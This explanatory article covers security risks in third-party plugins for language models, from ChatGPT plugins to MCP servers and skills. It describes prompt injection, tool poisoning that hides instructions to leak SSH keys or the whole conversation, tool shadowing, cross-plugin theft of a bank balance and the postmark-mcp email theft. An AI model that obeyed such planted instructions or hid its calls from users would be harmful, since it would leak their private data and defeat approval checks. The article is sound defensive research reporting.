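# Malicious and vulnerable third-party plugins for language models

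## What is a plugin, and whom does its user have to trust?

A language model by itself can only produce text. Its knowledge ends with its training data, and it cannot look up today's fares, read a mailbox or book a seat. A plugin is an add-on that the model calls or loads to get fresh information or carry out an action. Outside companies and individual programmers write many of them. The platform is the product that runs the model, connects it to plugins and shows the user the answers; ChatGPT is the best-known example. Vendors have called these add-ons actions, connectors, apps, MCP servers and skills, among other names, and "plugin" in the broad sense covers them all.

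Browsers and phones have run strangers' add-ons for decades, with familiar problems. Language models add a new one, because the plugin's author describes the plugin to the model in ordinary English, and the model reads the plugin's replies as text alongside the user's own request. When OpenAI announced the first ChatGPT plugins in March 2023, with Expedia, Kayak and Slack among the partners, it reported that its testers had found ways for plugins, without safeguards, to slip instructions to the model, send fraudulent email and misuse the information they received.

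### A flight search from start to finish

The travel site Kayak's plugin needed only two files, a manifest and an API specification. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023), an audit of OpenAI's plugin store, reproduced both in simplified form. The manifest held the plugin's name, a contact address, a link to its legal terms, its login method and two descriptions of what it does, one for people and one for the model. The description for the model is called the tool description, and it tells the model what the plugin does and when to call it. The API specification listed the requests that Kayak's server would accept and the data that each request needed. Kayak used the same sentence for both descriptions, although the format allowed them to differ.

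Suppose a user wants to fly to Lisbon on Friday and enables a plugin based on its name, the description written for people and a link to a privacy policy. The platform looked at the plugin before listing it, but the developer keeps the program on its own server. The platform then adds the tool description and the list of available requests to the model's context, which is the text the model uses to produce its answer. As a result, every conversation with the plugin enabled contains a few lines written by the plugin's author, which the user does not ordinarily see.

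When the user types the request, the model compares it with the tool descriptions of the enabled plugins and decides which plugin to call, if any. The user doesn't have to mention Kayak. ChatGPT still works this way in late 2026. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, it uses installed plugins automatically when they are relevant, though a user can also pick one by typing its name after an @ sign. The platform runs the model, but the model's choice depends on descriptions that the plugins' authors wrote.

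Next the model fills in the parameters, such as the date and the two cities. According to Kayak's specification, the plugin would approximate the starting point if the request left it out. The platform may also add details the user never typed, such as a country and state. Kayak's server receives all of this, but the user sees it only if the platform shows it.

The server then processes the request, and only its owner can see how. OpenAI required plugins to use HTTPS, the encryption that protects ordinary web pages. HTTPS stops eavesdroppers from reading the traffic but doesn't protect against a malicious server. The platform cannot tell from the reply alone whether the server queried the airlines, kept a copy of the search or made up a price.

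Finally, the model rewrites the plugin's reply. The user sees a paragraph in ChatGPT's style, perhaps with a link, instead of Kayak's results page. If a fare is wrong, the user can't tell from the paragraph whether the plugin returned a wrong number or the model misreported a correct one.

A plugin can now learn more about its user than those few parameters. According to an OpenAI help page, an app that a ChatGPT user has connected may draw on relevant parts of the conversation and, if the memory feature is on, on what ChatGPT remembers about the user. It may also see the user's IP address, device type and approximate location. Users can set how often ChatGPT asks before it reads or acts, from "always ask" to, for some apps, "allow all actions". These settings don't change what an app can reach, which depends on the access it received when the user connected it and on any limits that a workspace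 administrator sets.

Even to search for flights, a user has to trust the plugin's author to provide accurate fares and handle the user's data properly. The user also has to trust the platform to have reviewed the plugin competently, and the model to pick a suitable plugin and report its answer faithfully. If the plugin also fetches web pages or email, the user is exposed to whoever wrote them.

### From ChatGPT plugins to skills

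Plugins were more isolated in 2023 than they are now. They ran on remote servers. OpenAI's own code interpreter, which let the model run programs, had no internet access and worked in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what running code can read, change or contact.

ChatGPT plugins first became GPT Actions, which keep much the same structure. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* describes them as connections to outside services, defined by the builder of a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions and files). A bigger change came in November 2024, when the AI company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. A plugin that uses this protocol is called an MCP server. When a platform connects to one, the server sends a list of its tools, with a name, a tool description and the expected inputs for each. This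 list does the job of Kayak's two files. But any platform that supports MCP can use the same server, and the server can be a program on the user's own computer.

OpenAI also offered connectors, which linked ChatGPT to accounts such as Google Drive. It renamed them apps on December 17, 2025, according to Drio's *What Are ChatGPT Apps?*, and in *Connected apps* it tells developers to build them with MCP. According to Composio's *What are Connectors in ChatGPT and how do you use them?*, the app directory moved into a new Plugin Directory on July 9, 2026. The vendor Alpic reported at the time that the new directory also included the plugins of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools as it goes.) OpenAI now uses the word "plugin" again, but more broadly, for a package that can hold apps, skills or both. It is retiring custom GPTs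 and their Actions. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting GPTs* gives December 11, 2026 as the standard retirement date, though some workspaces have until February 2027.

| Form | Where it runs | What it can reach | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugin | Its developer's server | What the model sends, and any account the user links | Discontinued |
| GPT Action | A server that the GPT's builder specifies | What the model sends, and any account the user links | Days from standard retirement |
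| Remote MCP server | Its operator's server | What the model sends, and any account the user links | In use |
| Local MCP server | The user's computer | Files, programs and network, unless a sandbox limits it | In use |
| Connector or app | A remote service, usually | The linked account, within the permissions the user gives | In use as "app" |
| Skill | In the model's context; scripts run wherever the agent runs code | Whatever the agent can reach | In use |
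| Coding-agent plugin | Often the programmer's computer | Source code, stored passwords and the command line, as far as the agent's limits allow | In use |

A skill is a package of written instructions that an agent loads and follows. It is the kind of plugin least like the flight-search example, because it may have no server, in which case there is no request to approve or reply to check. Anyone who installs a skill agrees in advance to let the agent follow a stranger's instructions using that person's own permissions.

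Some plugins in ChatGPT's directory have an "OpenAI Verified" badge. OpenAI reviews these plugins for quality, reliability and usefulness, but warns that the badge does not replace an organisation's own privacy and security review.

### The basic attacks

Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and carelessly written programs build those commands by pasting a user's words into a template. In SQL injection, an attacker enters text that the database runs as part of a command. For example, a visitor to a fare-search site could type a fragment of SQL into the city box and get back every customer's record.

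In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection. In a prompt injection, the model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. For example, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the model emails the user's private data to a stranger because the page contains an instruction to do so. Both attacks work because commands and data travel in one string. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the two to the database separately, but a language model has no second channel because, as Willison puts it, "everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens". He also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to talk the model out of its rules. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the vendor, while the victim of a prompt injection is usually the user,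 so developers who confuse the two may wrongly dismiss prompt injection as someone else's problem.

An obedient model with real powers can easily become a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate powers for them. For example, a stranger emails a mail assistant and asks it to forward the owner's password-reset messages, and the assistant uses its permission to forward mail to send them.

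Exfiltration means moving data to someone who has no right to it. An assistant can do this without sending a message. For example, it can append a customer list to a web address and open that address, and the site's owner can then read the list in the server's log.

In remote code execution, an attacker runs code of their choice on someone else's computer. For example, a plugin that should run only one fixed command might pass along whatever text it receives, allowing an attacker to send text that starts a different program.

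### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule for telling when a set of plugins can leak data. The danger arises when one agent has access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate with the outside. A malicious message can still manipulate an assistant that reads mail but cannot send anything out, but the attacker gets no data from it. Loading an image from a website, or showing a link that the user then clicks, is enough to send data out.

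Users often assemble the combination themselves. One plugin reads mail, another fetches web pages, and neither developer knows what else the user has installed. Willison criticizes MCP for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources. A single plugin can also provide the whole combination. The official MCP server of GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, could read issues (public comments that anyone can file), read the user's private projects, and propose public changes. In May 2025 Willison described how two researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, filed an issue containing instructions for the model. When a user only asked the model to look at the issues, it published the names of the user's private projects.

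He recommends removing one of the three capabilities, and thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, does this by limiting outbound network requests. Engineers on Chromium, the open-source browser, have followed a similar rule since 2019, under which code may combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

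A hostile plugin supplies two of the three conditions for data theft by itself. Its tool description and replies are untrusted content, and every call to it sends data to a server the attacker owns. The third condition is met whenever the conversation contains something private.

The trifecta rule addresses only theft. An injected instruction to delete files or falsify an answer can succeed without any way to send data out. The rule also doesn't estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, and that likelihood has changed. In August 2026 Willison reported on a test that Anthropic had commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs. It covered 72 prompt-injection scenarios and three of Anthropic's models running its coding agent, Claude Code, in "auto mode", where software vets the agent's actions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that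 any such mode could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like a routine part of the job. The test also concerned coding agents, so its results may not apply to a chat assistant with a dozen connected accounts. The rule remains useful because it works even when the model follows an injected instruction.

### Hostile, careless or exposed

People use "plugin attack" for three different situations, which three hypothetical travel plugins can illustrate. An attacker wrote the first plugin and controls its tool description, server and replies, and it works exactly as he intended. Honest but hasty programmers wrote the second, which inserts the model's output directly into a database command, so anyone whose text reaches the model may be able to change the command. A careful and honest company runs the third, which fetches hotel reviews, but one reviewer has included instructions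 to the model in a review.

The distinction matters because the precautions differ. Checking who wrote a plugin may expose the crook, and reviewing the code should find the database mistake. Neither protects against the hotel review, since the plugin's author is honest and the code does what it should. Malice and carelessness can also look identical from outside. Iqbal and colleagues cautioned that the risks they found in ChatGPT's store might come from bugs or badly defined interfaces rather than intent. The situations also combine, as when an outsider's injected text reaches a plugin that doesn't check its input.

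The best-known classification of such cases is by OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit whose ranked lists of software risks many security teams use as checklists. Its 2023 list for language-model applications separated careless plugins from hostile ones. *LLM07*, "Insecure Plugin Design", was for people who write plugins. Its examples of bad practice include taking all input in a single text field, accepting raw SQL, and treating everything the model sends as if the user had written it. The use of third-party plugins came under *LLM05*, "Supply Chain Vulnerabilities", which covered whatever an application takes from outsiders, including code libraries, training data and finished models. LLM05 included a one-line scenario about a hostile flight-search plugin that produces fake links. It advised developers to use only reputable plugins and test them, and referred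 them to LLM07 for details. Together, the two entries offered much more guidance on writing a safe plugin than on recognising a malicious one. Honest plugins that fetch poisoned content fell mainly under prompt injection, the first entry on the list.

OWASP's 2025 list no longer includes "Insecure Plugin Design". Much of that entry's advice went into *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, which focuses more on how much harm a plugin can do once something has gone wrong than on how it checks its input. The causes it names are functions the task does not need, permissions wider than the task needs, and freedom to act without approval. In its main example, a developer picks a plugin that can read and send mail for an assistant that only has to summarise it, and a malicious message gets the assistant to forward sensitive information to the attacker. A read-only plugin would have prevented this. Hostile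 plugins stayed under supply chain, which was third on the 2025 list, but they also appear in the Excessive Agency entry as one possible trigger.

The current list, which OWASP (2026) published on August 3, ranks prompt injection first, excessive agency third and supply chain fourth. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article from a security vendor, explains how OWASP decided the order. For the first time, OWASP checked its community's vote against recorded incidents. It collected 7,714 from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. On the incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that defenders work hard on the problem, so fewer clean exploits reach the databases. That may be right, but databases of product flaws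 are also unlikely to include a trick that worked once on one person's assistant, and the incident count can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

OWASP has separate lists for agents and for MCP, and both have a supply-chain entry. The MCP entry, *MCP04:2025*, explicitly names third-party plugins and warns that a compromised component can alter an agent's behaviour without being detected, so a plugin from an honest developer can become malicious through a library it depends on. The distinctions between the situations are still unclear, though. When OWASP (2025) presented its agent list, it used the GitHub exploit as its example of a supply-chain vulnerability. The server in that case was GitHub's own and the malicious text came from an outsider's comment, so a company that had vetted its suppliers perfectly would still have approved the server.

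## What did an audit of ChatGPT's plugin store find?

The 2023 audit of ChatGPT's plugin store by Iqbal and colleagues, the source of the Kayak files described earlier, is still the best record of what a plugin store contained. OpenAI has since closed the store, but the same problems came up again with custom GPTs and then with ChatGPT apps. The later studies are easier to judge when compared with this one.

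### How the audit worked

The researchers listed possible attacks before they examined any plugins. They collected known attacks on websites, phone apps and smart-home devices, and kept those that a plugin, a user or the platform could carry out. They then added new ones by working through what each party could do to the others, without assuming that any of them was trustworthy. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the two parties involved and then by the attacker's goal. The platform can also be the attacker, for instance by logging the data that plugins return or by answering a request itself when the user wanted a particular plugin.

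Next they downloaded the manifests of the 268 plugins in the store on June 6, 2023, and fetched the API specifications from the developers' servers. They also looked at a few plugins added later. For each plugin, they noted what it did, whether it needed an account and what data it took. If the files suggested that an attack was possible, they installed the plugin in ChatGPT and tested the suspicious function. When a test revealed a new kind of attack, or ruled one out, they changed the taxonomy. They finished the work on July 31.

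| Parties | Attacker's goal | Plugins with the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin and user | Take over the user's computer | 2 |
| | Take over the user's account with another service | 27 |
| | Harvest the user's data | 35 |
| | Manipulate the user | 37 |
| | Refuse service to the user | 2 |
| | Overload the plugin (the user attacks) | 1 |
| Plugin and platform | Take over the model or the session | 6 |
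| | Divert or invent a plugin's answers (the platform attacks) | 1 |
| | Pollute the model's training data | 1 |
| Plugin and plugin | Take requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| | Take all requests on a topic | 14 |
| | Influence requests to another plugin | 2 |

One plugin can be risky in several ways, so adding up the rows doesn't give the number of risky plugins. Four more goals in the taxonomy have no count. Two of these are plugins favouring their business partners, for example by sharing user data, and platforms stealing data from plugins. Both could happen entirely on servers that outsiders can't inspect, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that nobody did either. The paper gives the least detail for the largest count, 37 for manipulating users. It describes methods, such as a travel plugin showing its most profitable tickets instead of the cheapest, but doesn't name any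 plugin when discussing this goal.

### Server keys and conversations

AutoInfra1 and ChatSSHPlug let ChatGPT manage a user's servers through SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote computer and run commands on it. A server keeps a list of the SSH keys it accepts. Users of AutoInfra1 had to add the plugin's key to that list and then give the plugin the server's public address. Users of ChatSSHPlug had to give the plugin their password or private key. In both cases, the developer could later log in without going through ChatGPT. Even if the developer was honest, anyone who broke into the developer's systems could get the same access.

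The 27 plugins in the account row pose a similar problem for users' accounts on other services. A plugin that manages someone's GitHub projects or Spotify playlists needs permission to use the account. A dishonest developer could abuse that permission or send users to a fake version of another company's login page.

PDF Exporter turned ChatGPT conversations into PDF files, which required sending the conversation to its server. In the researchers' test, the conversation included login details, and these were sent too. The plugin's privacy policy stated that it did not collect, store or share personal information, but the researchers found nothing in its specification that would filter any out. Reflect Notes, which let users save and reflect on their conversations, advertised end-to-end encryption, but the researchers saw the conversation go to it unencrypted. Some export plugins also made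 users sign in, so their developers could link each conversation to an email address.

Users who export a conversation should expect the export plugin to receive it, but ChatGPT also shared personal details in a more surprising case, a travel request to a plugin called Magic. The researchers typed a name, an email address, a date of birth and some health problems into the chat, then asked ChatGPT to arrange a trip. ChatGPT included these details in its request to Magic. Magic's developer had written in the tool description that ChatGPT did not need to ask for personal information such as a name or email address, but the researchers had already provided it.

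Clinical Trial Radar helped patients find medical trials. Its developer used the tool description to instruct the model to limit the data it collected and to anonymize what users typed. The audit found no sign that ChatGPT anonymized anything, and ChatGPT did not warn users against sharing too much. Both developers seem to have wanted less data than they received, but they relied on instructions to the model that the platform did not enforce.

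### Squatting

Squatting means copying the name, function or topic of another service to receive requests meant for it. On the web, a squatter might register a misspelled address and wait for people to mistype the real one. In ChatGPT, the model often selected the plugin, so a squatter could succeed by writing a tool description that made the model more likely to select theirs, even if the user made no mistake.

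The audit found two pairs of duplicate plugins in the store. The plugins in one pair were both called Upskillr and had the same code, but one was hosted by upskillr.ai and the other by bestviewsreviews.com. The plugin's function clearly matched upskillr.ai's business. When the researchers tried the bestviewsreviews.com copy, its server didn't respond, and they could not establish whether anyone had meant harm. The plugins in the other pair were both called Scraper.

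The Lexi Shopper plugin recommended products from Amazon and had the word "Amazon" in its tool description. When a user asked about Amazon products and told ChatGPT not to use a third-party service, ChatGPT called Lexi Shopper anyway. Tira, an online beauty shop, had its own plugin, but an outside company's plugin, Jio, also offered products from Tira's site. With both plugins enabled, ChatGPT called Jio when a user asked to shop from Tira.

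Expedia wrote in its plugin's tool description that ChatGPT should use the plugin "ALWAYS", and for "ANY" travel question. The authors enabled it alongside two competitors, Trip.com and Klook, and asked about travel. ChatGPT used Expedia without asking which service they preferred. Expedia is a well-known company offering a real service, so nobody lost money or data in the test. But a thief could have written the same description, and would then have received every travel plan that a user typed.

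A badly written description can have the same effect by accident. Tira was described to users as a seller of beauty products, but its description for the model left this out, and ChatGPT sent it requests for groceries.

Squatting continued after OpenAI replaced the plugin store with custom GPTs. In *LLM App Squatting and Cloning*, Xie, Hou and colleagues (2024) searched six stores of apps built on language models, including OpenAI's GPT Store. Their program generated variations on the names of popular apps, for example by adding "pro" or an emoji. They found 3,509 apps with copied or slightly altered names and 9,575 that copied another app's content or function. From samples, they judged 18.7% of the squatting apps and 4.9% of the clones to be malicious, with behaviour that included phishing and spreading malware.

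These apps are a broader group than plugins, since many consist only of instructions and contact no outside service. Some of the name matches are probably innocent. In a trial on ten popular apps, Xie and colleagues found 206 candidates, 106 of them for an app called "Python", which is also the name of a programming language. The share of malicious apps is therefore more informative than the raw count.

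### Effects on the rest of the conversation

AMZPRO helped sellers write product descriptions for Amazon, and its tool description included an instruction to reply in English. ChatGPT normally answers in the language of the question, but with AMZPRO enabled it answered in English for the rest of the session, even though it never called the plugin. In the example that Iqbal and colleagues published, a user asks in Urdu for a description of shoes to sell on Amazon. AMZPRO was designed for such requests, so the example is less dramatic than a takeover of an unrelated chat would be. Still, the tool description that ChatGPT loaded when the user enabled the plugin was enough to change its answers, and a hostile developer could have put a worse instruction there.

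The authors also found a case in which the model was probably at fault. They enabled Tira and another shopping plugin, Uniket, and asked for shoes. ChatGPT called both and listed the same products for each, but the links to Tira's site didn't work, and Tira very likely sold no shoes. They thought the model had made up Tira's results, which a user might well have blamed on Tira, though they couldn't rule out an error in the plugin.

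### What the counts mean, and OpenAI's reply

The authors recorded what a plugin could do if its developer were hostile. They mounted no attacks and did not look for weaknesses in any plugin's server. They found that 35 plugins could have harvested data, but nobody knows how many did. There could also have been more dishonest plugins than the files suggested. For example, the audit would have missed a plugin that asked only for two cities and a date if its developer then sold every search.

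The researchers considered submitting a harmful plugin to test OpenAI's review process, but decided against it because it might have hurt real users. They also noted that, according to a public post, one person was reviewing all the plugins. The store contained plugins that broke OpenAI's own rules. The plugin AI Agents included instructions to ChatGPT in its replies, and PlaylistAI asked users for money, although OpenAI prohibited both. Another plugin had spelling mistakes in its description, despite a rule requiring correct grammar.

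Before publishing, the authors sent their findings to OpenAI and informed the plugins' developers. OpenAI replied that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. It referred the authors to a separate form for problems with the model itself, such as invented answers, and they filled that in too. They also wrote back that the issues put users, plugins and the platform at risk and that OpenAI should take them seriously. At least one developer had also reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and OpenAI had not fixed it.

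The disagreement is partly about whose security counts. On a narrow reading, OpenAI's reply is correct for AutoInfra1, because a developer who holds the key to a customer's server has not broken into ChatGPT. The reply is much harder to defend for AMZPRO, which changed how ChatGPT itself behaved.

### What custom GPTs collected

The audit could show that some plugins took a lot of data, but it was too small to establish what was normal. In May 2024, Wu, Jaff, Iqbal and colleagues collected 119,274 custom GPTs and the 4,592 Actions they contained for *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024). Only 4.6% of the GPTs had any Actions. Third parties had written 83% of the Actions, so a user might trust a GPT's builder and never learn who received the data.

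An Action's specification describes each piece of data in words, so the researchers could study data collection without running anything. The wording varied widely, and one Action might request a "city" while another requested, in French, the name of a municipality. Three people sorted 1,000 descriptions by hand, starting from the categories that Android uses for phone apps. A language model then sorted the rest, using the most similar hand-sorted examples as a guide. The researchers added types for descriptions that didn't fit, which brought the total to 145. They checked about 2,000 of the model's decisions and found that roughly 92% were correct.

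Half of the Actions collected at least five types of data, and a fifth collected ten or more. Among GPTs with Actions, 9.1% had one that collected security credentials, although OpenAI prohibited this. About 6.1% of these GPTs collected API keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves to a service, and 0.7% collected passwords. One GPT for managing tasks requested a username and password and gave OAuth as the reason, but OAuth is a login method designed so that users don't have to hand over their password.

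Some Actions were for advertising, which was new. A recipe GPT called Healthy Chef had two Actions. One fetched recipes and received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences. The other, from the advertising company Adzedek, received the whole request, including health details. Another advertising Action, AdIntelli, was in 3.5% of the GPTs that had Actions, and collected keywords from the conversation along with the GPT's name. Wu and colleagues point out that a company with an Action in many GPTs could track a user from one to the next, as advertisers do across websites, but they did not show that AdIntelli did this.

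OpenAI required a privacy policy for each Action, but some of the links led to an empty page, OpenAI's own policy or a one-pixel tracking image. The researchers used a language model to compare each policy with the data that the Action collected, and found that only 5.8% of Actions disclosed all of it, even when vague wording counted as disclosure. The true share is probably higher, because a manual check found that about one in seven of the discrepancies the model reported was wrong, and a single such error was enough to exclude an Action from the 5.8%. The finding that the policies didn't mention most types of data is more reliable. All these figures are based on the data that the Actions' specifications asked for, which could differ from what users sent.

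A plugin can collect a lot of data without collecting too much, since a mail plugin, for example, has to receive mail. Two other studies tried to measure excessive collection and got very different results. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) examined the Actions in 5,498 apps and judged that 29.27% of Actions collected more sensitive data than they should, mostly Actions from little-known services. Wei, Zhao and colleagues used a stricter test in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025). They had a language model compare each GPT's instructions with the data its Actions collected, and then tried the suspicious Actions themselves.

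Wei and colleagues sampled 10,000 GPTs and found 1,568 that used outside services. Of these, 738 collected what the user typed, which is normal for a chatbot but includes anything private in the message. The researchers used a model to check 1,293 GPTs for unnecessary collection, and it flagged 18. They confirmed eight, found that four were false alarms, and could not test most of the others. Six of the eight collected email addresses for no good reason. One GPT asked for a "desired password" to protect an online CV, although the server then generated its own. Because people reuse passwords, the developer may have received one that the user also used for another account.

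Eight confirmed cases in 1,293 GPTs is well under 1%, compared with 29% of Actions in the other study. Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted as excessive, since a high threshold with a manual check yields fewer cases than a low threshold. The manual check would miss a service that had a plausible reason to ask for the data and then misused it.

### ChatGPT apps in 2026

The closest successor to the 2023 audit is *Confused ChatGPT* (2026), a security analysis of ChatGPT apps by Wang, Jha and Lin. They collected the public listings of all 888 apps in the directory on May 4, 2026, up from 122 the previous December. They also examined the code that apps run in the user's browser to display elements such as buttons and maps. In 75 apps, this code could post a message into the conversation for the model to act on. Developers had ordinary reasons for this, such as asking ChatGPT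 to summarize a result.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether one app could misuse this ability against another. They built a hostile app that finds tourist attractions and a harmless one that books hotels, and connected both to their own ChatGPT accounts. The attractions app answered a question about Tokyo correctly, but also put an instruction into the conversation. When the user later asked for hotels, ChatGPT told the booking app to search in Osaka. The attack succeeded on all six ChatGPT models they tried. In 2023, the taxonomy listed two plugins that might have been able to influence another plugin's requests. This experiment carried out the full attack, although the researchers never submitted the hostile app to OpenAI's review. They found no app in the directory using the undocumented settings that make the attack stronger.

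They reported the problem to OpenAI on March 9, 2026. OpenAI ruled it out of scope for its bug bounty programme, which treated prompt injection as model behaviour rather than a platform flaw. The 2023 authors received a similar answer. The method still worked in May.

OpenAI's written rules have changed more. Its *Plugin guidelines*, which apply to everything in the current directory, address problems like those the 2023 audit found. They prohibit copycat plugins and descriptions that steer the model towards one plugin over another, and they tell developers not to recommend "overly broad triggering", which would rule out Expedia's instruction. Plugins may not collect passwords or API keys, request the full conversation history or show advertisements. These rules would exclude ChatSSHPlug, PDF Exporter as it worked in 2023, and AdIntelli. But the old store also had rules, and it listed plugins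 that broke them. Nobody appears to have published a count of what the apps in the new directory collect, so it isn't known how many comply.

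## How does a hostile plugin steal data?

A plugin needs some data to work, and a dishonest developer can keep a copy. The plugin can also use its tool description to get the model to send more data, or have the model collect data from another plugin in the same conversation. The 2023 audit found no cases of data theft, but the security company Koi found one in September 2025.

### A copy of every email

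Companies use Postmark to send email from their software, such as invoices and password resets. Postmark kept the code on GitHub for an official MCP server that let a model send messages, use templates and track campaigns. An outside developer copied that code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers download packages. Postmark had never published its server on npm, so a programmer who looked for it there found only the copy.

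According to Koi, the developer was a software engineer from Paris who used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. The first fifteen versions of his package worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, released on September 17, 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025), had one new line of code that added an address on the developer's domain to the BCC field of every outgoing message. He received a copy of each message, and the other recipients could not see that he had.

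The model filled in the recipient, the subject and the text, and the plugin sent the email and reported success. The model played no part in the theft, and a more suspicious model would have behaved the same way, because the tool description did not have to change. Users trusted the code to send their email and do nothing else with it. To check that, they would have had to read every new version, because even a careful review of version 1.0.15 would have found nothing wrong. They could read the code because the package ran on their side, but the operator of a remote server could make the same change without publishing anything.

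ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the first upload to September 15, only two days before the malicious release. That left little time for the package to build trust in the way Koi described, with developers recommending it to their teams and relying on it daily before it turned malicious. The fifteen clean versions may have made the package look established, but Postmark's name and the working code probably did more to attract users.

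Koi's scanning software flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behaviour had changed, and its researchers then found the line. They asked the developer for an explanation and reported the package to npm. The developer didn't answer, but he deleted the package from npm himself. Copies that people had already installed kept sending email to him. Koi published its findings on September 25, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of dangerous packages, followed the next day. Postmark said it had no connection with the package and that its own service was unaffected. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider changing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

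Nobody knows how many emails the developer received. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 a day by assuming that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that these represented 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi called this a "guestimate", and only the download figure came from a record. ThaiCERT gives a total of about 1,643 downloads, which is consistent with 1,500 a week for a package that existed for less than two weeks. But one team can download a package many times, and some of the downloads were of clean versions, so 300 organisations could easily be too many. Koi's article also ends with an advertisement for a product it sells to block such packages.

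### Instructions in the tool description

The developer of postmark-mcp could steal only the emails that passed through his plugin. Tool poisoning, which hides instructions to the model in a tool description, lets a plugin get data it has no reason to receive. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* named the attack in April 2025.

Invariant Labs built a tool that added two numbers and also accepted a free-text note. The tool's description told the model to fill in the note with the user's private SSH key and a file of login details for other plugins. It also told the model not to mention this and to talk about arithmetic instead. The coding agent Cursor followed these instructions. It asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window left out most of the call's contents, including the key, so the call looked like simple addition.

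A poisoned tool description can also delay the theft until a certain phrase appears. In April 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated this in *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history*, using a hostile tool that posed as a spelling and compliance checker. Its description instructed the model to send the tool the whole conversation as soon as the words "thank you" appeared anywhere in it. This instruction was in the model's context before the user typed anything. The user could then chat normally, perhaps for a long time, until the phrase came up and the model called the checker, passing on every message so far and whatever other plugins had returned.

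Trail of Bits chose "thank you" because it is common and tends to come near the end of a conversation, when there is most to steal. An attacker who wants bank details could have the model wait for something that looks like an account number. The model would then call the tool rarely, and each call would be likely to contain something valuable. Trail of Bits considered this more attractive to a serious attacker than taking over the user's computer, which is easier to notice and may yield nothing worth selling. Trail of Bits didn't measure how often the trick worked.

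Both demonstrations rely on the platform passing along a tool's description as if it were accurate. Reading the description before installing the plugin helps only temporarily, because the plugin's operator can change the description after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull. Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp made a similar change, but to the plugin's code.

### One plugin exploits another

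A weather plugin may be able to get a user's bank balance without being given access to their bank account. *Trivial Trojans* (Croce and South, 2025) showed this by adding fewer than 25 lines to the sample weather server from the official MCP documentation. The new lines added a tool that sent data to a free website, where anyone with the right address could read it, and a ready-made prompt for personalised weather advice, which MCP servers can offer alongside their tools. The prompt told the model to look up the user's bank balance so that its advice would suit their budget, for example by suggesting a bus instead of a taxi.

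One of the researchers connected this server to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat program, along with a legitimate server for his own account at Monzo, a British bank. When he used the prompt to ask for a forecast, the model found the banking tool, used it to get his balance, and passed the balance to the weather server's new tool together with his location and the time. The balance, £1,469.36, then appeared on the website. The setup took less than two hours and cost nothing.

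The weather server had no permission to use the bank account and could not contact the banking server directly. The model was allowed to use both servers, which made it a confused deputy. Connecting the model to both servers also completed Willison's trifecta. The banking server supplied the private data, and the weather server supplied the untrusted content and a way to send data out.

The experiment is better evidence of what the software can do than of what users would approve. Claude Desktop asked for permission before every call, including the one that sent the balance away, and one of the researchers clicked "allow". Croce and South assumed that an ordinary user would do the same because the requests seemed to belong to the weather advice. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also noted that the victim must have a banking server installed and that its login to Monzo expires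 after 30 hours. However, the MCP documentation only recommends permission prompts, so another platform could have made all three calls without asking.

A hostile plugin can steal data even if the model never calls it. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that sends email and a hostile one that adds numbers. The adding tool's description contained a false claim that, for technical reasons, the email tool had to send every message to a specified address, which belonged to the attacker. When the user asked Cursor to email a named recipient, it sent the message to the attacker instead. Invariant Labs calls this tool shadowing. Because the adding tool never ran, a user who checked which tools Cursor had called would have seen only the email tool, and would have had to look at the address in the call to notice the attack.

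Other hostile plugins claim to prepare the input for another tool. *Les Dissonances* (2025) tested such plugins in LangChain, a popular software framework for building agents. One was a fake "path validator" to be used before a file reader. In every attempt, the model called the validator, and the validator obtained data meant for the file reader. The model also called a similar helper for a file-search tool every time, but that helper obtained data in only 55% of attempts.

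### How often models obey

A demonstration shows only that an attack can work, so several groups have tried to measure how often models follow the instructions in poisoned tool descriptions. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the largest early study, added a poisoned tool to the tool lists of 45 real MCP servers and tried 1,348 cases on 20 model settings. An attack succeeded if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful instruction. On average, 36.5% of attacks succeeded, with rates ranging from 5.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3-14b with step-by-step reasoning turned off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini.

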